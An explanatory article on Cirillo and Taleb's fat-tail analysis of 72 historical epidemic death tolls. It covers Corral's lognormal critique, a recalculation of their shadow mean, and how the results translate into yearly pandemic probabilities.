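# Cirillo and Taleb's study of pandemic death tolls and its use as a base rate for catastrophe

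## The claim and the historical record behind it

In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the statistician Pasquale Cirillo of Delft University of Technology and Nassim Nicholas Taleb of New York University, a writer on risk known for the idea of the "black swan", released the preprint *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). They analysed the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC and concluded that the largest events dominate so heavily that the average toll appears to be infinite, which would make the average of past epidemics a poor guide to the next one. *Nature Physics* published the study soon afterwards as *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), changing the abstract's description of the tolls from "extremely" to "strongly" fat-tailed.

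Cirillo and Taleb objected to a comparison, common among commentators in early 2020, of the new virus with car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders. One car crash does not cause the next, so a country's road deaths next year will be close to this year's. Infections multiply, and Cirillo and Taleb argued that anyone who judges them by the statistics of road deaths will mistake reasonable caution for paranoia.

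They also objected to how governments used compartmental models. The best known, the SIR model, sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and uses differential equations to calculate how fast people move from one group to the next. Cirillo and Taleb accepted such models as tools for understanding an epidemic, but wrote that they should never guide precautionary decisions, because uncertainty about the parameters compounds. For example, if each case infects 2 others, the tenth generation of infections has 1,024 cases; if each infects 2.4 others, it has about 6,300. A 20% error at the start becomes a sixfold error in the result, and a single-number forecast doesn't show this uncertainty. Taleb (2020) wrote more harshly that June, in a dispute with the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, that forecasting single values in such a domain violates "both common sense and probability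 theory".

Cirillo and Taleb recommended replacing these methods with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest observations instead of the average ones. Dutch engineers used it to plan dykes that could withstand the highest sea levels. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* gives a less extreme medical example, using weekly death rates from pneumonia and influenza between 1979 and 2011 to estimate a 3% chance each year that the rate will pass the highest value on record. For policy, Cirillo and Taleb pointed to the precautionary principle in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (2020), a note that Taleb wrote with Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam in January, when the outbreak was still centred on Wuhan.

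### Fat tails and infinite means

The argument rests on the survival function, which gives the probability that an event is at least a given size. Of the 72 epidemics in the table, 18 killed at least a million people, so the survival function at one million is 25%. Six killed at least ten million (8%), and one killed more than 100 million (1.4%).

The key property of this function is how quickly it falls. Suppose one epidemic in ten kills at least a million people. The probability of larger tolls could shrink from there along a thin tail or a fat one. In the thin tail below, an exponential curve, the probability falls by a factor of ten with every additional million deaths. In the fat tail, a power law, it falls by a factor of ten each time the toll is multiplied by ten.

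| Death toll of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 15 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 41 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> | about 1 in 170 |

If the distribution of pandemic death tolls had a thin tail, ten million deaths would be too unlikely to plan for. With the fat tail, a pandemic at least ten times as deadly as the last one is still about a quarter as likely as one at least as deadly as the last.

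Cirillo and Taleb call a distribution fat-tailed if, for very large sizes x, its survival function falls like x<sup>−1/ξ</sup>. A larger tail parameter ξ means a fatter tail. Other writers use the tail exponent α, which equals 1/ξ. The fat tail in the table has ξ = 1.62, the value that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics, so its α is about 0.62. Fat tails belong to a wider family of heavy tails, which fall more slowly than any exponential curve. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed in this sense.

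The mean of a fat-tailed distribution is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. If the possible tolls are split into bands (one to ten million deaths, ten to 100 million, and so on), each band adds its typical toll times its probability to the mean. With ξ = 1.62, tolls rise tenfold from one band to the next but the probability falls only 4.1-fold, so each band adds about 2.4 times as much as the one before and the sum grows without limit. With ξ = 0.5, the probability falls a hundredfold from band to band, so each band adds less than the one before and the sum is finite.

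Any list of epidemics has a finite average, but when the underlying mean is infinite, that average never settles and tends to jump whenever a new record event occurs. Real death tolls cannot have an infinite mean, because no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore wrote of an "apparently" infinite mean and used a mathematical transformation to account for the population limit. Cirillo explained in *The real risks of a pandemic* (2020), an account from the Delft university, that this correction shows the risks are large but not infinite.

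### Seventy-two epidemics

The data set runs from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19 in April 2020 and leaves out events with fewer than 1,000 deaths, such as SARS and MERS. Álvaro Corral of the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica in Barcelona noted in his critique of the study, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), that most of the entries come from Wikipedia's list of epidemics. Corral worked from the *Nature Physics* version, whose event count and largest death toll match the preprint's.

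Half of the epidemics killed fewer than about 76,000 people, but a few very large ones raise the mean toll to 4.9 million. The Black Death (137.5 million) accounts for 39% of all the deaths in the table. Adding the Plague of Justinian (62.5 million) and the Spanish flu (58.5 million) brings the share to 74%. Without the Black Death, the mean drops to 3.0 million.

The table lists COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, the midpoint between estimates of 117,000 and 150,000. In *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) gives 7.0 million reported deaths and 22.1 million excess deaths (deaths above the number that earlier trends would predict) for 2020 to 2023. At 22.1 million deaths, COVID-19 would be the fifth-largest event in the table, behind AIDS. Cirillo and Taleb fitted their curve only to epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, so COVID-19 was too small to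 be included in the tail in their original analysis.

The table has a second column that rescales each toll to today's population, because the same number of deaths was a larger share of the population when fewer people were alive. The Antonine plague of 165 to 180 killed an estimated 7.5 million people, 3.7% of the 202 million then alive. The same share of today's population is about 283 million. After rescaling, the Antonine plague overtakes the Spanish flu, whose toll becomes 194 million, and the Black Death's toll rises to 2.7 billion.

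Corral raised two objections to rescaling death tolls to today's world population. First, it is unclear why the world's population should be used when a disease reached only part of the world. Rescaling turns the 88,000 deaths in the Plague of Athens into 13 million, so the adjusted toll of an outbreak in and around one Greek city depends on population growth as far away as China. Second, linear scaling assumes that a disease would kill the same fraction of a larger and differently connected population, and Corral pointed out that outbreaks do not grow that way in simple models of contagion. The main results do not depend on the rescaled figures, because Cirillo and Taleb based them on the raw tolls. The objections matter when someone quotes a figure such as 283 million as the number of people an ancient plague would kill today.

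### Errors in the tolls

Cirillo and Taleb conceded that historical tolls are often anecdotal, and they ran two tests to see how much this matters. For one, they generated 10,000 copies of the data and let every toll in each copy vary at random between 80% and 120% of its recorded value. Then they estimated ξ again for each copy. It averaged 1.62, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and always stayed above 1. (That spread reflects errors in the tolls only. The uncertainty that comes from having so few large epidemics is about five times as big.)

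Twenty percent is a narrow band for these death tolls. It allows a range of 50 to 75 million deaths for the Plague of Justinian, while the table gives 25 to 100 million. The table gives 17 to 100 million for the Spanish flu and 75 to 200 million for the Black Death, though other estimates for the Black Death are 25 to 50 million. About fifty of the 72 entries have no range, only because Cirillo and Taleb's sources gave a single number.

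Some errors would do little damage, however. If chroniclers had doubled every toll, ξ would stay practically the same, because it depends on the ratios between events and not on their absolute size. Random errors that differ from one event to the next partly cancel. Exaggeration that grows with the size of the event would do more harm, and the largest events in the table do have the widest ranges. Cirillo and Taleb answer this problem better when they state that all their conclusions also hold for the lower estimates, the upper estimates and the rescaled tolls. The lower estimates cut Justinian to 25 million and the Spanish flu to 17 million at the same time, which is a much harsher test than the random 20%. But the preprint reports fitted values only for the average estimates, so readers cannot compare the results.

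The other test addressed the possibility that some events do not belong in the list. Cirillo and Taleb made another 10,000 copies of the list, removed between one and seven epidemics at random from each, and again found values of ξ that point to an infinite mean. This shows that the result does not depend on any particular handful of minor entries. It is a weaker check on the influence of the largest epidemics, because even when seven are removed, any given epidemic, including the Black Death, remains in 90% of the copies.

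### Gaps in the list

Cirillo and Taleb also offered the removal test as a response to the problem of missing epidemics. Corral, who had first commented on the study in July 2020 in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disagreed outright. Resampling a biased list produces shorter lists with the same bias, so if the table omits the small epidemics of the Middle Ages, deleting entries cannot correct for the omission.

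The table shows clear signs of bias. Between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the English sweating sickness of 1485, it lists only the Black Death. After 2000 it lists about one event every two years. Only two of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths appear in the first half of the list, which covers events up to 1813. Corral attributed most of this to lost or uncollected records, and had little trouble finding omissions: a Spanish chronicle of epidemics printed in 1803 describes ten with more than 10,000 deaths each that the table lacks, including two (1283 and 1394) from the medieval gap, and such omissions are not peculiar to Spain.

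Chinese epidemic records are also sparse for earlier periods. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* uses 5,338 epidemic records from a Chinese compendium, and only 247 of them predate the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368. Better documentation may explain part of the later increase, according to the study. A record in the compendium does not necessarily describe an epidemic with at least 1,000 deaths, so these records cannot simply be added to the 72. Still, Cirillo and Taleb's table has just one entry named for China, the plague of 1910 to 1912.

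Such gaps do the most harm to the base rate, the past yearly frequency of a kind of event, which forecasters use as a starting estimate for the future. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses from influenza, follows the insurance convention that a yearly probability of 1% corresponds to one event in 100 years. The 72 epidemics since 429 BC average one every 34 years. The same table has one every ten years between 1485 and 2000, and one every two years since 2000. A forecaster could defend any of these rates, which differ by up to a factor of 17.

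Part of the difficulty is choosing the reference class, the set of past events a forecaster treats as comparable to the one ahead. The table lists a smallpox outbreak that killed 3,000 people in Montreal alongside a century of AIDS. It counts the third plague pandemic, from 1855 to 1960, as one event, but lists the plagues of London, Seville, Naples and Marseille separately, although historians regard them as later waves of the pandemic that began with the Black Death. Merging those waves would leave fewer, larger events. Corral added that medieval and modern epidemics spread differently and face different defences, so a list that mixes them may fit neither period.

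Gaps in the historical record seem to distort the estimated distribution of epidemic sizes less than the estimated rate of epidemics. Corral repeated the analysis with only the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, a more evenly recorded period that excludes the Black Death and COVID-19. A power-law fit gave an exponent of 0.33, compared with 0.34 for the full list. Corral did not conclude that the gaps are harmless, because the shorter list may be incomplete to a similar degree.

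## Whether the death tolls follow a power law

Corral's exponents of 0.34 and 0.33 are meaningful only if the tolls follow a power law. Cirillo and Taleb supported that assumption with four diagnostics. Corral ran the same diagnostics on artificial data from a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, and could not tell the results apart from those from the real data.

### Four signs of a fat tail

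The maximum-to-sum ratio divides the largest toll so far by the total of all tolls so far, adding the epidemics in order of date. If the mean is finite, the ratio eventually falls to zero, because any single toll becomes a negligible share of the growing total. For 72 draws from an exponential distribution, the ratio would average about 0.07. In the epidemic table, it is 0.65 just after the Black Death, 0.53 just before the Spanish flu and 0.39 at the end. Cirillo and Taleb took the fact that it does not approach zero as a sign of an infinite mean. They also tested the squares, cubes and fourth powers of the tolls, and those ratios did not approach zero either. The Black Death accounts for 68% of the sum of squares, which suggests that the variance is infinite too.

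A log-log plot shows the survival function with both axes in powers of ten, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope −α, while an exponential curves steeply downwards. Cirillo and Taleb saw a roughly straight decline among the larger tolls. The table has 35 epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths, 18 with at least a million, six with at least 10 million and one with at least 100 million. On a straight line, each tenfold rise in the threshold would divide the count by the same factor. Here the factors are 1.9, 3 and 6, so the line bends downwards, although the last factor depends on a single event.

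The mean excess function, e(u) = E[X − u | X ≥ u], gives the average amount by which events above a threshold u exceed it. It is flat for an exponential distribution and rises in a straight line for a power law with a finite mean. In the epidemic table, it rises from 9.9 million at a threshold of 100,000 deaths to 18 million at one million and 43 million at ten million. Cirillo and Taleb left out the three most extreme points, as textbooks advise, and read the upward trend as a sign of a fat tail.

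Corral objected that this plot cannot support an infinite mean. When α is below 1, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold, so the plot estimates a quantity that does not exist. Its rise also has a simpler explanation, which would apply to any very uneven list. Moving the threshold from 100,000 to one million removes half of the epidemics but only about 1% of the deaths, so the average toll of those remaining nearly doubles.

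The Hill estimator gives a number for ξ. With the tolls sorted from the largest, X<sub>1</sub>, downwards, it averages the logarithms of the k largest tolls relative to the k-th:

ξ = (1/k) × [ln(X<sub>1</sub>/X<sub>k</sub>) + ln(X<sub>2</sub>/X<sub>k</sub>) + … + ln(X<sub>k</sub>/X<sub>k</sub>)]

For example, the sixth-largest epidemic killed ten million people, and the top six tolls are 13.75, 6.25, 5.85, 3, 1.85 and 1 times that number. The logarithms of these ratios average 1.32, so the Hill estimator gives a ξ of 1.32 and an α of 0.76. Cirillo and Taleb plotted the estimate for many values of k and concluded that ξ is above 1. Corral pointed out that the estimator can only return positive values, because no toll in the sum is smaller than X<sub>k</sub>. It will give a positive ξ even for lognormal data, whose true ξ is zero, and the estimate will be large if the tolls vary enough.

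In *Are your data really Pareto distributed?*, Cirillo (2013) generated 500 values from a lognormal and showed that the log-log and mean excess plots of the largest 118 looked as they should for a power law. Telling a lognormal from a power law on a mean excess plot took more than 10,000 observations on average. These plots can therefore rule out a power law but not establish one. In the epidemic study, Cirillo and Taleb cited this paper when they called the log-log plot necessary but not sufficient evidence. They then supported the log-log plot with a mean excess plot, which has the same weakness.

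### The lognormal alternative

Corral fitted a truncated lognormal, cut off below 1,000 deaths to match the rule for entering the table. Its centre is about 35,000 deaths, and its spread is enormous (σ = 3.60), so that one standard deviation multiplies or divides the toll by 37. It fits all 72 epidemics with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that most samples from the curve itself would match it less well than the real data do. The power law fits only from about 33,000 deaths upwards, which leaves 43 epidemics, with a p-value of 0.21. (That low figure is not a mark against the power law, because Corral's procedure picks the lowest threshold at which the p-value exceeds 0.20.)

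The table below uses the published parameters of both studies to compare how many of 72 epidemics would exceed a given size under each curve. Cirillo and Taleb's curve, a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1.62, starts at 200,000 deaths.

| Death toll of at least | Actual epidemics | Corral's lognormal | Cirillo and Taleb's fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 55 | 54 | – |
| 100,000 | 35 | 33 | – |
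| 1 million | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 million | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Above 200,000 deaths, where both curves apply, the lognormal and the fitted generalized Pareto are practically the same up to the largest recorded toll. Data from this lognormal should therefore usually produce an estimate similar to 1.62. A generalized Pareto fit, unlike the Hill estimator, can return zero or a negative number, but this similarity makes a clearly positive result weaker evidence of a fat tail.

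Corral then simulated lognormal samples of 72 tolls each and applied the diagnostics to them. For the maximum-to-sum ratio, Corral arranged the simulated tolls in the historical order of sizes, so that the largest came 11th, as the Black Death does. The ratio fell but did not reach zero, even though it eventually must for a lognormal. The mean excess rose with the threshold, and the Hill estimates were positive. The results varied widely between samples, and those for the real data fell within the simulated range on every measure.

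Corral also compared the two curves with a likelihood-ratio test. A power law is a limiting case of the truncated lognormal, so the lognormal, with one more adjustable parameter, can never fit worse. Corral therefore tested whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. In practice, the result depends on the spread of ln(toll/threshold) divided by its mean, a ratio that is 1 for a power law and lower for a lognormal. For all 72 epidemics together, the ratio is about 0.6, and Corral could reject the power law. For the 21 largest, those above about 360,000 deaths, it is about 0.7. Corral could not reject the power law for these because it often produces ratios that low with so few events.

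In each of the simulated lognormal samples, Corral also found a group of largest events for which the test could not reject a power law. These groups ranged from 3 to 68 events and averaged 23, close to the 21 in the real data. The upper part of a very wide lognormal is nearly straight on a log-log plot, and a small sample cannot reveal the slight bend. The test result therefore does not establish that the largest epidemics follow a power law while ordinary ones follow a lognormal.

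The bend shows up in the exponent. Corral's estimate of α rises from 0.34 at a threshold of 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000, and passes 1 at the highest thresholds, where the mean would be finite. The Hill formula gives a ξ of 1.62 for the 18 largest epidemics, 1.32 for the top six and 0.97 for the top five. This kind of steady drift is typical of a lognormal but generally not of a power law with α below 1. The crossing at 1 is weak evidence by itself, since it depends on about five epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb could also reply that they claim a power law only for very large events, so drift at lower thresholds does not contradict them, but that would leave only a handful of epidemics to support the claim.

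Corral's findings also hold without the Black Death. For the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, the lognormal again fits the whole list (p = 0.85), and the power law passes the likelihood-ratio test only for the 15 largest. Corral concludes that the data are compatible with a power law but don't favour one, and that other curves without fat tails, such as the Weibull distribution, might fit as well as the lognormal.

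### Reasons to expect a power law anyway

A theory of how epidemics grow might settle the shape of the tail where statistics alone may not. Corral granted that there is a reasonable theoretical case for a power law. The case starts from a branching process, in which each infected person infects a random number of others. If the average number is below one, outbreaks die out and large ones are exponentially rare. If it is above one, an outbreak either dies out early or grows without limit. Outbreak sizes follow a power law, with α = 1/2, only if the average is exactly one.

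The value of 1/2 comes from a random walk that tracks the number of active cases. Each step removes one case from the list and adds the people it infects, and the outbreak ends when the list is empty. When each case infects one other on average, the expected length of the list stays the same from step to step. The chance that the walk lasts at least n steps, and so that the outbreak reaches at least n cases, then falls like 1/√n, which makes an outbreak 100 times as large only ten times less likely.

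Diseases are unlikely to infect exactly one new person per case by chance. Corral's explanation is that people's responses bring them to that rate. A disease that spreads faster grows until people isolate the sick or avoid one another, and an effective response lowers the number of new infections per case to about one. Diseases that spread more slowly never cause epidemics large enough to affect the tail. The largest epidemics would then all have spent much of their course near the critical value of one.

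This model assumes that a fixed share of the infected die, that the population is unlimited and that infections spread without regard to geography or social networks. It also requires the response to bring transmission close to one new infection per case, although a weak response might leave it higher and a strict one might end the outbreak. If superspreading makes the number of people infected by one case follow a power law, α rises above 1/2, which makes the tail thinner but still fat. Corral considered a fat tail plausible on these grounds, but insisted that a plausible theory does not make the statistical evidence any stronger.

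Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, derived a power law from growth rates instead. Suppose that deaths multiply by e<sup>ρ</sup> over an epidemic, where ρ is the growth rate times the duration. If ρ is exponentially distributed across epidemics with mean m, the probability that deaths multiply by more than x is x<sup>−1/m</sup>, a power law with α = 1/m. In their illustration m is 2, so α is 1/2. A million draws of ρ give an unremarkable histogram, but after exponentiation a single draw dominates the others. Exponentiation magnifies errors in an estimated growth rate in the same way.

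The argument explains well why tolls vary so much, but it cannot be used to tell whether they follow a power law or a lognormal. The power law comes from assuming that ρ is exponentially distributed. If ρ were normally distributed, the same calculation would give a lognormal.

### How much depends on the answer

Cirillo and Taleb do not appear to have published a reply to Corral. Corral returned to the dispute in *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) and cited no reply. Two weeks after Corral posted the first comment, Taleb and colleagues repeated that a power law had been shown to represent pandemics and described the lognormal as milder, without mentioning the criticism. To answer Ioannidis's charge of selection bias, they randomly selected 30 of the 72 epidemics nine times and found values of α below 1 each time. Lognormal data this spread out should also pass that check, because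 a random selection tends to preserve the shape of the full list.

A footnote in the original study partly answers this. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the estimate of 1.62 is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, and Cirillo and Taleb conceded that more data might make the mean finite. They maintained that the variance would still be infinite, which requires a ξ of at least 0.5, and that the sample average would remain unreliable. This allows for a somewhat thinner power law but not for a lognormal, whose mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. The standard error is calculated on the assumption that the generalized Pareto curve is correct.

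The footnote's practical warning still holds. Corral's lognormal has a mean of about 26 million deaths per epidemic, five times the 4.9 million average of the recorded tolls, so relying on that average would be a mistake under either curve. Taleb (2020) made a similar point in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, arguing that whether wealth follows a power law or a lognormal can be irrelevant in practice when the variance is high. This seems right for the probability of a disaster. The chance that an epidemic in this class kills at least a billion people is about 1 in 400 under Corral's lognormal and 1 in 250 under Cirillo and Taleb's curve, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the historical record.

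The expected death toll depends heavily on the choice of curve. In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already reached one million deaths. The raw data gave 21 million (a plain average of the 18 tolls in the table gives 19 million), the lognormal gave 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gave infinity. The WHO later estimated 22.1 million excess deaths, which is close to the raw-data estimate, but one outcome cannot show which average was right. Even under the lognormal, half of the epidemics that reach a million deaths stop below about 4.5 million, and rare, much larger ones raise the mean.

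Corral called the lognormal's expected toll of 109 million exaggerated but concluded that nobody should disregard the risk from a lognormal tail, and Cirillo and Taleb would agree. Corral also accepted that assuming a power law is more cautious for risk management, but denied that caution is evidence about the shape of the tail. Neither curve gives a usable expected toll as it stands. More than half of the lognormal's 109 million comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive.

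## From the tail to expected deaths and yearly probabilities

To calculate an expected toll, Cirillo and Taleb had to cap deaths at the total population, because a fat-tailed curve extends beyond it. In their earlier study of war deaths, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they noted that if the mean were truly infinite, war would eventually cause human extinction.

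### The dual distribution and the shadow mean

Extreme value theory models fat tails with curves that have no upper end. To use these curves on bounded data, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale of death tolls so that the world population moved to infinity. They called the stretched tolls the dual distribution. A real toll y becomes

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

where L is the smallest toll under consideration and H is the world population (7.7 billion in 2020). A toll of half the population, 3.85 billion, becomes 5.3 billion. A toll of 99% becomes 35 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. Tolls far below H hardly change.

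They then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest stretched tolls. A theorem of extreme value theory supports this choice: for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approach this shape as the threshold rises. If an epidemic has passed the threshold u, its chance of reaching at least z is

S(z) = [1 + ξ(z − u)/β]<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

Of the 72 epidemics, 25 (34.7%) reach the threshold of about 200,000 deaths. The scale β determines how far epidemics typically exceed this threshold. Cirillo and Taleb estimated β at 1.17 million, with a standard error of 0.54 million, and the tail parameter ξ at 1.62. With these values, the predicted median death toll for epidemics above the threshold is 1.7 million. The actual median is 1.5 million, so the fitted curve describes the middle of this group well.

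The last step converts the fitted curve back to real tolls and takes the average. Cirillo and Taleb called the result the shadow mean, because it includes epidemics larger than any in the record. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they reported a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. For the whole list, including the smaller epidemics, the shadow mean was 7 million and the sample average was 4.9 million.

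### Recalculating the shadow mean

The published parameters do not seem to give the published result. The recalculation below appears neither in the study nor in Corral's critiques. It uses the study's formula,

E[Y] = L + (H − L) × e<sup>a</sup> × a<sup>1/ξ</sup> × Γ(1 − 1/ξ, a), with a = σ/(ξH)

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard integral, and σ is a scale. With L at 200,000 and the fitted β as the scale, the shadow mean above the threshold is about 57 million. The reported 20.1 million appears only with a smaller scale of about 211,000, which Cirillo and Taleb obtained by multiplying β by 0.347<sup>ξ</sup>.

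That smaller scale belongs to a curve for all 72 epidemics, which already includes the 34.7% chance of passing the threshold. Because the formula grows roughly as σ<sup>1/ξ</sup>, using the smaller scale multiplies the answer by 34.7%. Cirillo and Taleb then multiplied the result by 34.7% again to get the average for the whole list, so they seem to have counted the same factor twice.

| | Mean above 200,000 deaths | Mean of all listed epidemics |
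|---|---|---|
| Recorded tolls | 13.9 million | 4.9 million |
| Shadow mean as reported | 20.1 million | 7 million |
| Shadow mean with β as the scale | 57 million | 20 million |

The war study supports this reading, because in it Cirillo and Taleb derived the same formula for a curve that starts at the threshold and used the fitted scale, σ, without rescaling it. With their war parameters, the formula gives about 31 million deaths, compared with 37 million in their table. Rescaling σ would make the match worse. For epidemics, Corral noted a typo in the formula printed in *Nature Physics* and took the expression from another paper by Cirillo and Taleb. The preprint's formula agrees with the war study's, so the typo does not explain the gap.

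The correction strengthens Cirillo and Taleb's warning that the sample average understates the risk, but 57 million is still not a reliable number. Moving ξ down by one standard error (0.52), with β fixed, gives about 14 million, almost the same as the sample average, and moving it up gives 147 million. About 40% of the 57 million comes from epidemics that would kill more than 63% of humanity, far beyond anything in the table.

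### The assumed cut-off

Corral pointed out that the transformation barely changes the data. Even the Black Death's toll rises by less than 1%, from 137.5 million to 138.7 million, so the fit would be practically the same without it. The transformation matters only when the curve is converted back, at death tolls that nobody has observed.

The change is small partly because Cirillo and Taleb used today's population as the limit for every century. The Black Death killed about 35% of the 392 million people alive at the time. Using that population as H would raise its toll by 23%, to 169 million.

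In the 2024 paper, Corral called the transformation ad hoc and unphysical. A power law without an upper limit gives some probability to tolls above the world population. The transformation moves nearly all of that probability to tolls just below the limit, so the probability density rises sharply near total extinction. In Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve, about two-thirds of the epidemics that kill more than 90% of humanity also kill more than 99%, though there is no epidemiological reason to expect this.

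To measure the effect, Corral simulated 20 million tolls from a power law with α = 0.62, starting at 200,000 deaths, and applied different cut-offs. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation gave a mean of 26.5 million deaths. A power law that stops at the world population gave 18.3 million, and variants of the transformation gave between 3.9 and 20.7 million. With an exponential cut-off, the mean ranged from 2.7 to 21.4 million, depending on the toll at which the cut-off took effect.

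These means are probably all too low. Corral's simple power law implies that only nine of the 25 largest epidemics should have killed a million people. In fact, 18 did, and the generalized Pareto curve implies 16. The relative differences remain, however. If the fitted generalized Pareto curve stops abruptly at the world population, the shadow mean falls from 57 million to about 39 million.

Corral also doubted that the world population is the right upper limit for a death toll. Under finite-size scaling, a method physicists use to study how a system's size restricts events within it, the largest events can grow more slowly than the system. In a branching process where each case infects one other on average, outbreak size grows with the square of the number of generations, but the population within reach grows exponentially. The practical ceiling could then be far below the number of people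 alive. Finding it would require data on where the victims of each epidemic died, which the historical list lacks.

The 72 tolls cannot be used to tell which curve is right, because most of these curves differ noticeably only above about a billion deaths. Corral put the chance of an event that large appearing in such a list at around 1%. Under Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve, the chance is closer to 25%, but fewer than a billion people were alive for most of the period covered. Corral concluded that calculating the mean is pointless and recommended other measures of risk.

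### From severity to a yearly chance

The probability that an epidemic passes a given size depends less on the cut-off than the shadow mean does, as long as that size is well below the world population. But both measures apply only once an epidemic large enough for the list has begun, so a base rate also requires the number of such epidemics per year.

An epidemic that killed 10% of the 2020 world population would kill 770 million people. Under Cirillo and Taleb's fit, 34.7% of listed epidemics pass 200,000 deaths, and 1.3% of those reach 770 million, so a listed epidemic has about a 0.5% chance, or 1 in 220, of killing that many people. At the list's average rate of one epidemic every 34 years, the yearly chance is about 1 in 7,500. At the rate since 2000, one every two years, it is 1 in 440. The same calculation with Corral's two fitted curves gives the other rows.

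| Curve | Chance per listed epidemic | Yearly chance at the average rate | Yearly chance at the rate since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's fit | 0.5% | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 440 |
| Corral's lognormal | 0.3% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 630 |
| Corral's power law | 1.9% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 110 |

The power law in the last row is probably too pessimistic, because Corral's estimates of α rise at higher thresholds. Using the lognormal instead of Cirillo and Taleb's fit changes the answer by less than a factor of two, but the choice of rate changes it by a factor of 17.

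The higher rate comes mostly from small outbreaks that would have left no record in earlier centuries, yet the calculation applies the severity curve for the whole historical list to each of them. Of the dozen epidemics listed since 2000, only the 2009 swine flu had passed 200,000 deaths when Cirillo and Taleb compiled the table, and COVID-19 has since done so. Two such epidemics in 20 years, each with a 1.3% chance of reaching 770 million deaths, give a yearly chance of about 1 in 760. A rate based on two events is very uncertain, but it counts the same kind of epidemic as the severity curve.

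### A data set with its own rate

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated both the severity and the frequency of epidemics from the same record. They collected data on 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with known death tolls for 182. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease and left out epidemics that were still active or that vaccines or treatments had ended.

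Marani and colleagues measured intensity, which is deaths per year divided by the world population, instead of total deaths. An epidemic that kills 0.1% of humanity in one year is therefore more intense than one that takes ten years to kill the same share. Intensity has no fixed upper limit, because a short epidemic can have a very high yearly rate, so they did not need an assumption about the cut-off near the world population. But converting intensity into a total death toll requires knowing the epidemic's duration.

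A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the intensities had ξ = 1.40, again above 1. The number of epidemics per year changed by a factor of nine over the centuries, but Marani and colleagues assumed that the distribution of intensities stayed the same. If each epidemic has probability P of staying below some intensity, all n epidemics in a year stay below it with probability P<sup>n</sup>. Subtracting the average of P<sup>n</sup> over a 20-year window from 1 gives the yearly chance of at least one epidemic reaching that intensity in that period. For an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu, this chance ranged from 0.11% to 0.89%.

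The best-known figures from this study are out of date. Marani and colleagues originally estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu would now occur every 400 years on average, and that a person had a 38% lifetime chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) changed these figures to 877 years and 17%. The corrected paper's opening summary still has the old 38%.

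The lifetime figure does not refer to COVID-19 as it actually happened. The pandemic was killing about 2.5 million people a year by official counts, an intensity of 0.33 per thousand. Marani and colleagues multiplied this by eight, because modelling suggested that some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without distancing and other restrictions. They first estimated that an epidemic of this higher intensity would occur every 209 years. Over a lifetime of 100 years, the chance of at least one is

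1 − (1 − 1/209)<sup>100</sup> = 38%

With the corrected interval of 523 years, the same formula gives a lifetime chance of 17%. For the actual intensity of 0.33 per thousand, the corrected interval is 129 years and the lifetime chance is 54%. Marani and colleagues calculated that the 17% would rise to 44% if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they thought possible within decades.

### Simulated epidemics

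Catastrophe modellers in the insurance industry fill gaps in the historical record with simulated events. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues applied this approach to epidemics in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a Center for Global Development working paper. They simulated the coming year 100,000 times, with diseases spreading through a model of the world's population, travel and medical care. In the simulations, pandemic influenza and new coronaviruses killed an average of 2.5 million people a year. Events with more than 50 million deaths were 1.4% of the simulated epidemics but caused 68% of the deaths.

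The historical list is compatible with this average but barely tests it. At the recalculated mean of 20 million deaths per listed epidemic, one epidemic every 34 years would kill about 600,000 people a year on average, and one every two years would kill 10 million.

The simulated tail is much thinner than Cirillo and Taleb's. Madhav and colleagues expect an event that kills at least 68 million people once in 100 years, and one that kills at least 220 million once in 1,000 years, so an event ten times as rare is about three times as deadly. In a power law with ξ = 1.62, it would be about 40 times as deadly.

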